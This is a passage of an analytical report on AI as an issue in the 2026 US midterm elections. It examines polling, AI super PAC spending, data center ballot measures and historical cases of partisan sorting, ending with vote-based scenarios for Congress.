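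The wording of Navigator's poll may partly explain the Democrats' 9-point lead. Respondents chose between Democrats and "Trump and Republicans", and 52% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, so naming him may have lowered Republican support somewhat.

Republicans had a small lead on AI in the New York Times/Siena poll, but Democrats led on every other issue. Democrats were ahead by 7 points on the economy and on immigration, 8 on the cost of living and 10 on the deficit. Their margin on AI was thus 9 to 12 points worse than on those four, which is evidence against the idea that Democrats already owned AI as an issue. Results on AI also varied widely by age, with Republicans trailing by 32 points among voters under 30 and leading by 15 among those aged 45 to 64.

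Other pollsters found Democrats well ahead. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, based on a survey taken within a week of the Times/Siena release, described the Democratic advantage as significant. After the election, Hart Research found Democrats 21 points ahead on AI data centers among voters in battleground areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). Climate Power, an advocacy group that welcomed the data center backlash, released that figure, so it needs confirmation from a pollster without a stake in it. The figure fits the wider pattern, in which the parties' voters differ more over data centers than over safety rules, and Democrats have a stronger claim to an advantage on data centers than on AI as a whole.

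### How much AI weighed in the vote

The best evidence that AI helped Democrats comes from the exit polls. In NBC's, 23% of voters called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Lau and colleagues describe the question as covering both AI and data centers. Voters who answered "crucial" backed House Democrats by 66% to 31%. In the AP Voter Poll of roughly 100,000 midterm voters, about a quarter called AI crucial, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump’s economic policies, poll shows* (2026).

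The Democrats' 35-point lead among these voters doesn't show that AI changed their votes. Democrats may call more issues crucial, because people whose party is out of power have more to complain about. A woman who decided in the spring to vote against Trump's party could call prices, corruption, health care and AI all crucial in November. She would add to the Democratic lead among "AI voters" even though AI had not changed her vote.

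By comparison, about nine in ten voters called the cost of living crucial or major, and about six in ten of them backed Democrats. The AI group was therefore around 6 points more Democratic than a group that included nearly everyone. If AI alone caused that difference, it added about 1.4 points to the Democratic share of the national vote (23% of voters times 6 points). The exit poll is not enough to determine the true effect, which could be zero if voters in the AI group were already more Democratic for other reasons, or larger if they would otherwise have leaned Republican.

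Other issues also ranked higher than AI. According to *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (Boak, Yoo and Lodhi, 2026), more than half of voters called government corruption crucial, slightly more than said the same about the cost of living. Both shares were about twice the share who called AI crucial.

Few midterm voters told pollsters that AI drove their vote. In a post-election survey by Cygnal, a Republican firm, AI came last at 1%, according to its founder's panel remarks reported in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). Navigator, whose pollsters work for Democrats, surveyed 3,000 midterm voters and found that the cost of living was the top motive, followed by health care, corruption, immigration and the war with Iran. *The Receipts* (Xu, Tang and Smedley, 2026) does not list AI among the main motives.

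The 1% and the 56% can both be accurate, because a voter can call half a dozen issues crucial or major but name only one as the main reason for her vote. The 56% almost certainly overstates how many votes AI affected, while the 1% may understate it, since a secondary issue can still decide how an undecided person votes.

Voters had preferences on AI even though the issue had low salience. Cygnal's respondents included AI companies and data centers, along with health insurers and drug companies, among the industries that Democrats should crack down on. Navigator Research's *The Issues That Built the Blue Wave* (2026) reports that voters preferred the progressive position on AI to the conservative one by double digits. But they did so on nearly every issue in the survey, including immigration, so the result does little to distinguish AI from other issues.

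The exit pollsters also combined opposition to data centers with worry about AI itself, so the 23% is an upper limit on the share for whom AI safety in particular was crucial.

### Conflicting figures on harm

News organizations published different figures for the share of voters who expect AI to do society more harm than good. The share was about six in ten in the AP Voter Poll and 57% in CNN's exit poll, which agree once rounded. NBC's figure was two-thirds, according to NDTV Profit. The gap between CNN and NBC is surprising because they probably used the same interviews. They published identical figures on the importance of data centers and on opposition to building them nearby.

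Exit poll figures often change after election night. CNN's 2025 exit polls combined interviews at polling places with thousands conducted before the election, and the pollsters planned to weight the answers to match the official results, according to the CNN report that KION carried. CBS News (2026) also warned that its percentages might have changed since publication. But reweighting is unlikely to explain a gap of 9 or 10 points. Even if Democratic voters were 30 points more pessimistic about AI than Republican voters, correcting the parties' vote shares by 5 points would change the national figure by only 1.5 points.

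A more plausible explanation is that the two percentages were calculated from different groups of voters. If 14% of voters skipped the question or chose neither answer, 57% of all voters would be 66% of those who chose an answer. This is only a guess, and the 57% figure is safer to use because it is close to the AP's. By all three figures, most voters expected harm.

### Two funding networks

The companies and investors with the most at stake in AI policy spent heavily on the election, mainly through two networks of super PACs. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Each network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The spending and win records below come from a report NDTV Profit published within days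 of the election, when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards on AI |
| Prominent backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and other advocates of AI safety |
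| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Andreessen and Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each. Amodei gave Public First's network $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic has given millions more to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on the condition that it not spend the money on elections. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, lead Public First.

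Leading the Future won 85% of its races and Public First 59%, but the difference mostly reflects which races they chose. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, where its candidates would have won anyway. Sledge calculated that by late October only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Spending on safe seats can still earn goodwill, and White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, describes the cryptocurrency industry using the same tactic to gain access and improve its apparent record.

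In the tracker White describes in *Election results*, a race is competitive if forecasters rate it a toss-up or leaning to one side. She counted twelve such races with crypto or AI money that had a winner by the morning after the election, and the industries' side had lost nine. That total is weak evidence about AI, because most of the money came from crypto groups. They spent more than $64 million in Ohio alone trying to keep Democrat Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, but he won.

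Her list includes five competitive races in which Leading the Future or Public First had spent money, some of it only in the primary:

| Race | Network and its position | Winner | Did the network's side win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, for the Republican | Democrat | No |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future, for the Republican in her primary | Democrat | No |
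| Colorado 8th District | Public First, against the Republican | Democrat | Yes |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First, for the Republican in his primary | Democrat | No |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, for the Republican in his primary | Republican | Yes |

The side that favored stricter rules won four of the five races, and Democrats also won four. In the Carolinas and Colorado, the Democratic victory was also the better result for advocates of regulation, so those races can't show whether party or AI mattered. Alabama and Nebraska are more informative because Public First had backed Republicans there. One lost a district that his party had redrawn in its own favor, and the other held a seat in a strongly Republican state. Two races are far too few to show that voters rewarded Republicans for support from the safety side. Stan cites a Fortune tally showing that, in the closest races,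 most Republicans whom either side backed lost.

The donors are more divided by party than the networks. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million across the whole election and the Brockmans gave $50 million, both mainly to Republicans. In mid-October the investor Ron Conway, Leading the Future's only named Democratic funder, distanced himself from the group and ruled out further donations. If Zaller is right that donors and activists shape what parties stand for, the donors' divide is a more worrying sign of partisan sorting than the networks' spending on both parties. But some of these donors had reasons besides AI to support Republicans, including taxes and cryptocurrency.

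### The Bores primary and the South Carolina Senate race

The networks' largest fight was within one party, in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

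Leading the Future could claim that it had punished Bores for writing a state AI law. But the result doesn't show that Democratic voters disliked such laws, because the candidate they chose also promised to act on AI safety. Miller and colleagues say technology money buried Bores, although his allies at Public First outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one. Perhaps neither network's money decided the race.

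The victory hurt Leading the Future. It mobilized safety advocates, and Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million gift after heavy criticism from OpenAI employees. He had already given $25 million once that year. Both networks then largely stopped supporting candidates directly in contested general elections.

South Carolina was the main exception. Donald Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024, but by the autumn of 2026 the Republican senator, Darline Graham, was at risk of losing. Groups linked to Leading the Future spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million supporting her, depending on the count. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Carson concluded that supporting data centers can't help a candidate.

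The result fits his view but is weak evidence for it. Much of the money arrived in the final weeks because Graham was already at risk of losing, so her defeat can't show that the money or her position on data centers hurt her. Andrews also campaigned on protecting children online and keeping phones out of schools. Democrats won in several other states that Republicans usually carry, including Texas and Kansas.

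### Candidates who don't fit the party pattern

Several winners had positions or backers that one would not expect from their party:

- **Celeste Maloy**, a Republican congresswoman from Utah, had Public First's support. She had introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear-related risks.
- **Byron Donalds**, a Republican, won the race for governor of Florida after Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for him. He then came out in favor of state AI regulations that the network's funders oppose.
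- **Jared Moskowitz**, a Florida Democrat, kept his House seat after Leading the Future spent over $300,000 on him in the primary season.
- **Ben McAdams**, a Utah Democrat, was among the network's top beneficiaries, but he called for federal guardrails.

The cases of Donalds and McAdams show why campaign money is poor evidence of what a politician will do. A network that wants influence with future lawmakers may support people who disagree with it, and they owe it nothing. A researcher who classified Donalds by his donors would have misidentified his side in the dispute over state law.

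Public First also supported Democrats from different wings of their party. It spent more than $1.6 million helping Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, defeat a challenger from her left. It also helped elect Scott Wiener, the author of California's SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. These new members know the subject well and could give House Democrats a clearer position on it. The wins for Maloy and Donalds mean that Republicans with an interest in AI rules also remain in office.

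### Data centers on the ballot

Voters also decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, and the side opposing development won 40 of them. According to Mills, voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have supported or eased construction. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for data centers and other projects. NDTV Profit counted 43 cities that voted for restrictions, and it isn't clear how the two counts relate.

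A ballot measure is a better test of opinion than a candidate's victory because voters decide a single question with no party label attached. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said that Democrats and Republicans voted much alike in the areas that passed restrictions. But the measures appeared mostly where a data center had already become a local dispute, so their 40-to-1 record overstates how well they would do elsewhere.

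The exit poll is more representative, and in it 76% of voters opposed a new data center in their community. Republicans' views of data centers rarely outweighed their party. Most Republicans were opposed too, yet they voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

Many of the objections to data centers have little to do with AI safety. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults in which people explained their opposition in their own words. Environmental harm came up in 28% of answers, quality of life in 15% and utility costs in 10%, while 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and the industry.

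### A Democratic issue or a national swing

Those survey researchers make the most careful case that the backlash won votes for Democrats. They found that 48% of people who opposed data centers planned to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25% for the Republican. That comparison proves little by itself, since Democrats are more likely to oppose data centers, but opposition was still associated with a Democratic vote after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographic traits.

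The result doesn't show whether voters changed their minds about Trump or data centers first. A voter who had soured on Trump over prices might have adopted the Democratic view of data centers afterward, and controlling for party wouldn't capture that change if she still called herself a Republican. The survey also took place in August, before the end of a campaign in which many Republicans moved away from supporting unrestricted construction.

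Democrats in Ohio, Texas, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania attacked data centers and won, which is consistent with the issue having some effect. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that her party's message about beating China had failed where it needed to work. But the whole country moved toward Democrats in 2026, so their winning candidates would have had a winning record on almost any issue they stressed.

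Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had promised to make the state the center of AI development, then announced that it would stop issuing permits for data centers. Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, also grew more skeptical of data centers as the election approached. Abbott lost and Shapiro won. If voters had mainly been judging candidates on data centers, Abbott's reversal should have helped him. However, his opponent, Gina Hinojosa, argued that it was a pause "in name only" and may have persuaded voters that he didn't mean it.

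A national swing explains more of the evidence with fewer assumptions. About two-thirds of voters said that Trump's policies had made the economy worse, and about eight in ten of them voted for Democrats, so this group alone gave Democrats more than half of all votes cast. *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats' midterm victory* (Edwards-Levy, 2026) describes the party's voters as united against Trump but divided over which issues matter most. AI may have added a little to the Democratic margin, especially where data centers raised electricity prices, but nobody has shown that it decided a race.

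A better test would compare Republicans who opposed data centers before the campaign with Republicans in similar districts who supported them. The issue probably influenced some voters if those who opposed data centers lost fewer votes relative to 2024, and probably didn't if both groups lost about the same number.

Politicians may act on the stronger interpretation anyway. Greg Casar, who chairs the House progressive caucus, called the results an early tremor of an "AI earthquake", and Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, expects members of Congress to fear voters more than the industry's money. But Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, warned against treating local opposition to data centers as a national mandate. He heard voters complain more about a world changing beyond their control than about any specific thing AI had done.

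Even if voters come to trust Democrats more than Republicans on AI safety, Democrats can't pass binding rules through the ordinary legislative process without Republican help. With 56 senators, they need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes usually required to end debate. If Trump vetoes a bill and every member votes, overriding the veto will take 11 Republican senators and, based on the 1 December count, as many as 31 House Republicans.

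## How party leaders can turn a shared concern into a partisan one

Republican votes for binding AI rules will be harder to win if Republican voters come to see such rules as the other party's cause. A concern that both parties' voters share can become partisan in five steps:

1. Leaders of the two parties take opposed positions.
2. News media report those positions as a dispute between the parties.
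3. Partisans who follow politics closely adopt their leaders' position.
4. Less attentive partisans pick it up from them and from repeated coverage.
5. Legislators who dissent risk losing their party's primary, so fewer of them do.

The process reinforces itself, because voters hear a clearer message from each party as its dissenters lose their seats or stop speaking up.

### Climate change

Both parties once supported environmental protection, and Richard Nixon, a Republican president, signed several of the country's most important environmental laws. *Climate-Change Views*, Riley Dunlap's analysis for the polling firm Gallup, describes how that shared support broke down. The parties' environmental voting records in Congress differed modestly starting in 1970, noticeably after Republicans won the House in 1994, and enormously by 2008. Voters divided later. Until the mid-1990s, Democrats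 were only about 10 points more likely than Republicans to want more spending on the environment.

Conservative commentators such as Rush Limbaugh began attacking the evidence for global warming in the 1990s, and did so particularly in 1997, when governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol on cutting emissions. The table gives the party gap on each question in Gallup's polls from that year and from March 2008.

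| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of global warming have already begun, 1997 to 2008 | 46% to 76% | 47% to 41% | −1 to 35 |
| News coverage exaggerates its seriousness, 1997 to 2008 | 23% to 18% | 34% to 59% | −11 to −41 |
| Most scientists believe it is occurring, 1997 to 2008 | 51% to 74% | 39% to 56% | 12 to 18 |
| Human activity is the main cause, 2003 to 2008 | 68% to 73% | 52% to 42% | 16 to 31 |

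Begley's *GOP vs. Dems* gives slightly different figures for the first question, which would put the gap at 4 points in 1997 and 34 points eleven years later. In both sets of figures, the parties went from near agreement to a gap of about 35 points.

Most of that change came from Democrats: the share who believed warming had begun rose by 30 points, while the share of Republicans who did fell by 6. But Republicans accounted for most of the change on whether the news exaggerates warming. Republican leaders talking their voters out of believing in climate change would therefore explain only part of the data.

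Attentive partisans seem to have learned their views from politics. In *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, Tesler (2017) compared two scientific findings that many conservatives reject. Among conservatives, exposure to political news was perhaps the strongest predictor of doubts about climate change, but it had no influence on views of evolution. If conservatives had simply distrusted scientists, political news should have mattered about equally for both.

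The overall gap between the parties was 35 points, so less attentive voters must have moved too. If only the most attentive third of each party had changed its mind, the gap could not have passed 33 points, even if every attentive Democrat had taken one side and every attentive Republican the other.

There is less evidence for the last step. Bob Inglis, a South Carolina Republican who had proposed a carbon tax, lost his 2010 primary by a wide margin. He had also voted for the 2008 bank bailout, so it is unclear how much his position on climate contributed to his defeat. The loss may still have frightened colleagues who agreed with him.

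The order of events fits the five steps, but it doesn't prove that leaders caused the divide. McCright and Dunlap (2011) describe how companies, think tanks and environmental groups were also taking sides. These groups could have influenced politicians first and voters later. Leaders also don't fully control when an issue comes up. *Time to Wake Up* (2021), an analysis of congressional speeches from 1996 to 2015, found that the climate agenda in Congress adapted to news stories and outside events. A serious AI accident could similarly force politicians to take positions they would rather avoid.

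### Which party's cues moved Republicans

Voters can respond to the other party's leaders as well as their own. Merkley and Stecula (2020) argue in *Party Cues in the News* that Republicans became more skeptical of climate science largely in reaction to Democratic leaders. They combined nearly 200 polls into yearly measures of skepticism from 1986 to 2014 and quarterly measures from 2001, and used software to measure party cues in news coverage. Changes in skepticism followed cues from both parties' leaders, especially Democrats. Their experiment on party cues, with 3,000 Americans, supported the same conclusion.

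An essay from the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental research group, similarly argues that conservatives heard about the dangers of climate change mostly from politicians they already opposed, and that mainstream conservative outlets were less uniformly dismissive than people tend to assume.

The polling alone can't rule out that Democratic speeches and Republican doubts were both responses to something else, such as a proposed energy tax. The experiment helps here, although its participants came from an online marketplace for small paid tasks and were not a random sample of Americans. If the finding carries over to AI, Democrats could make safety rules less popular among Republicans by campaigning loudly for them, even if no Republican leader argued against the rules.

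A Republican president who favored action might have had the opposite effect. John McCain, the party's 2008 presidential nominee, had proposed limits on carbon emissions, and Dunlap asked that year whether he would bring Republican voters closer to his view. McCain lost, so the idea went untested. Pacific Standard's *Climate Change Is Becoming a More Polarizing Topic* reports a later update by Dunlap and two colleagues, in which 75% of Democrats and 41% of Republicans said the effects of climate change had begun. The 34-point gap was almost the same as in 2008.

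### When cues fail

People rely on party cues most when they can't easily judge an issue for themselves. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) makes this point about climate science, which few voters can check. Advanced AI is at least as hard to judge. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in the United States, Germany and Italy in which only 24% of people knew that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, work by prediction.

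Voters also learn from direct experience. Trump wanted data centers built quickly, but opposition to local ones rose by 15 points among Republicans between Annenberg's two 2026 surveys. Homeowners can read their electricity bills and see the construction site down the road, but they are unlikely ever to see an AI model escape its developer's control. Experience therefore makes party cues less influential on data centers than on safety rules.

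Cues are also weaker when a party's leaders disagree. Republicans have heard Trump argue for speed and Senator Josh Hawley call for testing and legal liability. Blackburn has proposed her own broad federal AI bill, while Obernolte has discussed a framework with the White House, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*. In another survey by the institute, which campaigns against overriding state AI laws, voters agreed more with statements on AI by Hawley and Pope Leo XIV than with one by the investor Marc Andreessen (*Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*). The statements differed in content as well as speaker, so the comparison doesn't show how much Hawley's name mattered.

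Some experimental evidence suggests that unexpected disagreement helps. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) tested conversations in which Democrats and Republicans met either disagreement from their own side or agreement from the other, and found that these conversations reduced polarization. Hearing a senator dissent on the evening news may have less effect than a conversation, but it would also show a voter that her party has no single position.

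### COVID-19 and children's online safety

COVID-19 divided the parties within months. Presidents and governors had to decide almost immediately on closures and masks, and later on vaccines, in an election year with constant news coverage. Nearly everyone experienced the restrictions directly and many people had the disease, but such experience evidently does little to prevent a partisan split when people disagree about who is to blame and what to do.

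Once the parties had divided over pandemic health measures, it was hard to find a spokesperson who could reunite them. Baxter-King and colleagues (2025) ran ten experiments with 85,191 respondents over two years of the pandemic, testing endorsements of health measures by leaders, experts and celebrities. Depending on the case, the endorsements divided people according to how they felt about the endorser, backfired, or had no effect. The experiments tested ways to persuade people and did not track how the original divide opened, so they are better evidence about repairing a split than about its cause.

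An AI emergency could divide voters just as fast if it forced the government to act. If the FRONTIER Act became law, the first order suspending a model would come from one party's administration, and the other party's leaders would have to decide within days whether to defend it.

Children's online safety has so far remained a concern in both parties. Blackburn, a Republican, has made it one of her main causes, and Annie Andrews, a Democrat, campaigned on it in South Carolina. Even the FRONTIER Act's original section overriding state laws exempted state protections for minors. In a poll for the advocacy group Common Sense Media, 86% of voters preferred an approach that protects children and teenagers online, and 7% preferred one that generally avoids regulation to promote growth (*New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*). Republicans in the same poll opposed the 2025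 moratorium by 50% to 31%.

The 86% figure covers all voters, so there could still be a sizable gap between the parties. The question also offered few attractive reasons to choose the other side. Politicians' behavior is better evidence. No prominent leader in either party argues that children need less protection, so voters have no opposing cue to follow. Politicians do disagree about methods, including age checks and whether federal law should override state law. They could similarly agree that AI is dangerous and still fight over how to address it.

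### The danger of choosing only cases that sorted

Climate change and COVID-19 are famous partly because they divided the parties. Anyone who studies only such cases will overestimate how often shared concerns become partisan. A fairer method would be to list every technology issue on which the parties broadly agreed in, say, 1995, and count how many had divided them by 2025. The list could include genetically modified food, robocalls and data privacy as well as climate change.

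*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) studied how state legislators handled AI between 2019 and 2022 and found broad cooperation between the parties. Its four case studies, from Idaho, Colorado and Illinois, tend to overstate that cooperation because they cover only enacted laws, and bills with support from both parties are more likely to pass. The paper also surveyed legislators in 44 states, but only 129 of the 7,355 contacted replied. It is therefore more useful for explaining why cooperation was possible than for measuring how common it was.

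Whether an issue appears to have stayed bipartisan also depends on how much time has passed. The environment would have looked bipartisan in 1975, and children's online safety may no longer look that way in twenty years.

### What leaders have told voters about AI

According to Jacobson and colleagues, legislators could cooperate on AI in those early years because neither party had given them a position to follow. A bill could trigger a partisan fight through how its sponsors described the problem, what kind of rule they proposed, which groups joined in, or which existing policy area it fell under. Sponsors could often avoid a fight by placing AI in a quieter area, such as insurance pricing. This became harder as lobbying grew more coordinated and legislators moved from study groups to stronger rules.

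Presidents Joe Biden and Donald Trump sent opposing signals early. In October 2023, Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The next month, his vice president, JD Vance, told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The administration later renamed the federal AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Few voters follow executive orders or agency names, so these were probably stronger cues for activists and legislators than for the public.

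Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI" concerned political bias in the chatbots that federal agencies buy, which has little to do with whether an AI system could help someone build a weapon. But "safety" can also refer to the limits that companies put on what chatbots will say, and Republicans who regard those limits as censorship may come to distrust the word. Accusations of bias do affect how people respond to chatbots. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), an experiment with 2,144 participants, found that a chatbot was less able to talk people out of misconceptions when they thought it was politically biased.

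David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, dismissed people who warn of catastrophe as "doomers". Voters can learn from the word which people to disregard without knowing anything about a policy. The label doesn't fit party lines well, though, since many Republican voters share the fear.

Early in 2026 the administration clashed with Anthropic, a company that supports stronger AI rules, over its refusal to let the military use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, as The Washington Times reported. Republicans who followed the dispute could conclude that AI safeguards get in the way of national defense, though those who worry about government surveillance could just as easily side with the company.

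Trump's messages in September 2026 were also mixed. He refused to slow AI down, but on 29 September he signed a voluntary safety accord with six AI companies, including Anthropic. AP-NORC had finished interviewing for its September poll the day before, so the 22-point party gap on whether AI is moving too fast was measured after his refusal but before the accord. With these two actions, he signaled to Republicans that safety is a reasonable goal but binding rules are not. If voters follow that cue, the parties could divide over binding rules while remaining equally worried about AI.

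Republican voters had not adopted the administration's position on AI rules by the summer of 2026. The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported that in August 2025, shortly after a White House plan opposed regulation of AI, majorities of both parties still favored five regulatory proposals before Congress. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that relied on voluntary steps by AI developers. Weeks later, 64% of Republicans in the AI Policy Institute's poll supported a formal review before release, according to the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* Many respondents had probably never heard of the plan or the order, so these results may not mean that voters rejected the administration's cues.

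Democrats have sent a clearer message about AI companies than about AI rules. Many of their 2026 candidates ran against technology billionaires, but the party's leaders disagree about how strict the rules should be. Merkley and Stecula's findings suggest that the campaign against billionaires could lead Republicans to side with the companies. But populist Republicans attack the same companies, which gives their voters a reason to agree with Democrats. Republican voters rarely had such a reason on climate change.

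Primary voters have not clearly begun to punish dissent. The pro-safety network Public First backed a Republican in Alabama and another in Nebraska, and both won their primaries, though voters may have chosen them for other reasons. The failure of Fiefia's bill in Utah suggests that party leaders can suppress dissent among legislators well before the party's voters care about an issue.

### How each party rates AI companies

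The Axios Harris Poll 100, a yearly ranking of well-known companies' reputations, shows a growing partisan gap over AI companies. In 2024, OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats. By 2026 the gap was 12 points, Axios reported. It also widened for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok. Anthropic's gap was only 1 point, and it ranked 15th overall, compared with 68th for OpenAI.

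According to The Washington Times, Anthropic first entered the ranking in 2026, so there is no earlier score to show whether its gap stayed at 1 point while OpenAI's grew. Its dispute with Trump may have kept Republicans from rating it as favorably as they rated other AI companies, or made Democrats like it more. Its gap may also have always been small.

John Gerzema, who heads The Harris Poll, said that AI firms other than Anthropic had "all shifted to the right". But the gap between the parties' views of OpenAI could have grown by 11 points because Republicans warmed to the company, Democrats cooled on it, or both. In the same survey, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year. The Democratic figure doesn't fit The Washington Times's claim that Democrats have "almost no favorable view" of AI companies.

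Trump's support for the AI industry is a plausible cause of the partisan split over OpenAI's reputation, and Axios suggests that his support reassures some Republicans. Age could also explain the split, since younger voters lean Democratic and 42% of Generation Z expected AI to harm jobs and wages for people like them, compared with 33% of millennials. Comparing Democrats and Republicans of the same age would help separate the two explanations. Even if a split remained among people of the same age, it would not show how voters feel about safety rules.

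### Experiments with party labels

The best test of party cues would randomly tell some people that Democrats support an AI safety rule, tell others that Republicans do, and tell a third group nothing about the parties. No published experiment appears to have done this for a specific AI rule and reported the effect. Several come close:

- *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) told people about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic or Republican candidates, then asked about AI policy. The party labels were attached to candidates' conduct, not to a proposed rule. One group had 1,477 respondents, who rated Republicans far above Democrats. About 41% of them wanted to halt and forbid the development of powerful AI for the time being.
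- Mitts and Raviv (2024), in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, randomly varied both the content of messages about AI and their source, in a representative American survey. The messages covered racial bias, automation and language models, not catastrophic risk.
- Ma and Miles (2025) used the right design on a different subject. In two experiments they randomly varied the parties' positions on an imaginary trade agreement. People supported it significantly less when their own party opposed it or the other party backed it.

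In late 2024, Battiston and colleagues gave 11,418 people in three countries either no statement or an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation from an invented politician with no party label. Without a statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 points and the balanced one by 4, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The statements brought people's views closer together, because those who began with positive views responded more to the pessimistic statement and those who began with negative views responded more to the optimistic one. The optimistic and balanced statements also lowered the share of people willing to sign a petition by about 3 points.

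The researchers think this helps explain why politicians had avoided AI, an issue that neither divided nor mobilized voters. But American politicians have since campaigned on it, and voters know which party those politicians belong to. The experiment suggests that arguments about AI don't divide people by themselves. Together with the trade experiments, this makes party labels a likely source of any future split, though nobody has yet tested arguments and party labels together on AI safety.

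Other researchers think voters are already dividing. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey by Borwein and colleagues of about 6,000 people in the United States and Canada. The researchers sorted respondents into four groups by what they expected AI to do to jobs, prices and product quality. People who saw AI as a threat preferred policies that slow or prevent job losses, while optimists preferred help for workers to adapt. These beliefs correlated with political preferences, which could give party leaders a division to exploit. However, the survey was about economic effects rather than safety, and the correlation doesn't show that party leaders caused the division.

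A direct test of party cues on AI safety would not be especially expensive. A pollster could describe the same audit requirement to everyone, randomly vary only which party supports it, and measure how much the gap between Democrats and Republicans changes between the two versions. If 500 Democrats and 500 Republicans saw each version and about 65% of every group supported the rule, the margin of error on that change would be about ±8 points before any weighting. A sample of 2,000 could detect a large cue effect but might miss one of 5 points.

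## Building scenarios in which the parties divide, agree or split

A scenario is a consistent account of how the future could unfold under a set of assumptions, so it can be useful even if it is unlikely to come true. Writers of AI scenarios usually vary how fast the technology improves or how many companies lead. They could also vary party alignment by keeping the technology, the companies and the president constant and changing only how many legislators in each party support binding safety rules.

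### Four worlds defined by votes

The best measure would be a roll-call vote in Congress on enforceable duties for frontier developers, with no clause about state law. If there were such a clause, a disagreement over state law, which may now divide Trahan and Obernolte, could be mistaken for a disagreement over safety. The table sorts the possible results into four worlds, one of which has a reversed version.

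| World | Democrats voting for the rules | Republicans voting for the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Shared-concern | More than half | More than half |
| Divided-parties | More than half | Fewer than a quarter |
| Divided-parties, reversed | Fewer than a quarter | More than half |
| Speed-consensus | Fewer than a quarter | Fewer than a quarter |
| Internal-split | Any other result, so that at least one party has between a quarter and a half in favor | Same |

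A quarter is a useful dividing line because Republicans will hold 44 Senate seats in 2027 and 2028, and exactly a quarter of them, 11, would have to join every Democrat to override a veto. In the ordinary divided-parties scenario, a president who opposes the rules can therefore always block them.

In the speed-consensus world, safety rules get few votes, and majorities of both parties vote for faster construction or for measures to keep ahead of China. Without those majorities, few votes for safety rules could simply mean that legislators weren't interested in AI.

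Congress has not yet held a vote of this kind, so bill sponsorship and public promises are the nearest substitutes. The definitions also leave out voters, who could agree across party lines while their legislators divide.

### The votes available in 2027 and 2028

The table shows how many Republican votes the Democrats would need if every member voted. It uses their 56 senators and the 259 House members they had in the 1 December count. The last column assumes that six Democratic senators and 26 Democratic representatives, about a tenth of each group, vote no.

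| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed, all Democrats in favor | Republicans needed, a tenth of Democrats opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 0 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 4 (9% of them) | 10 (23%) |
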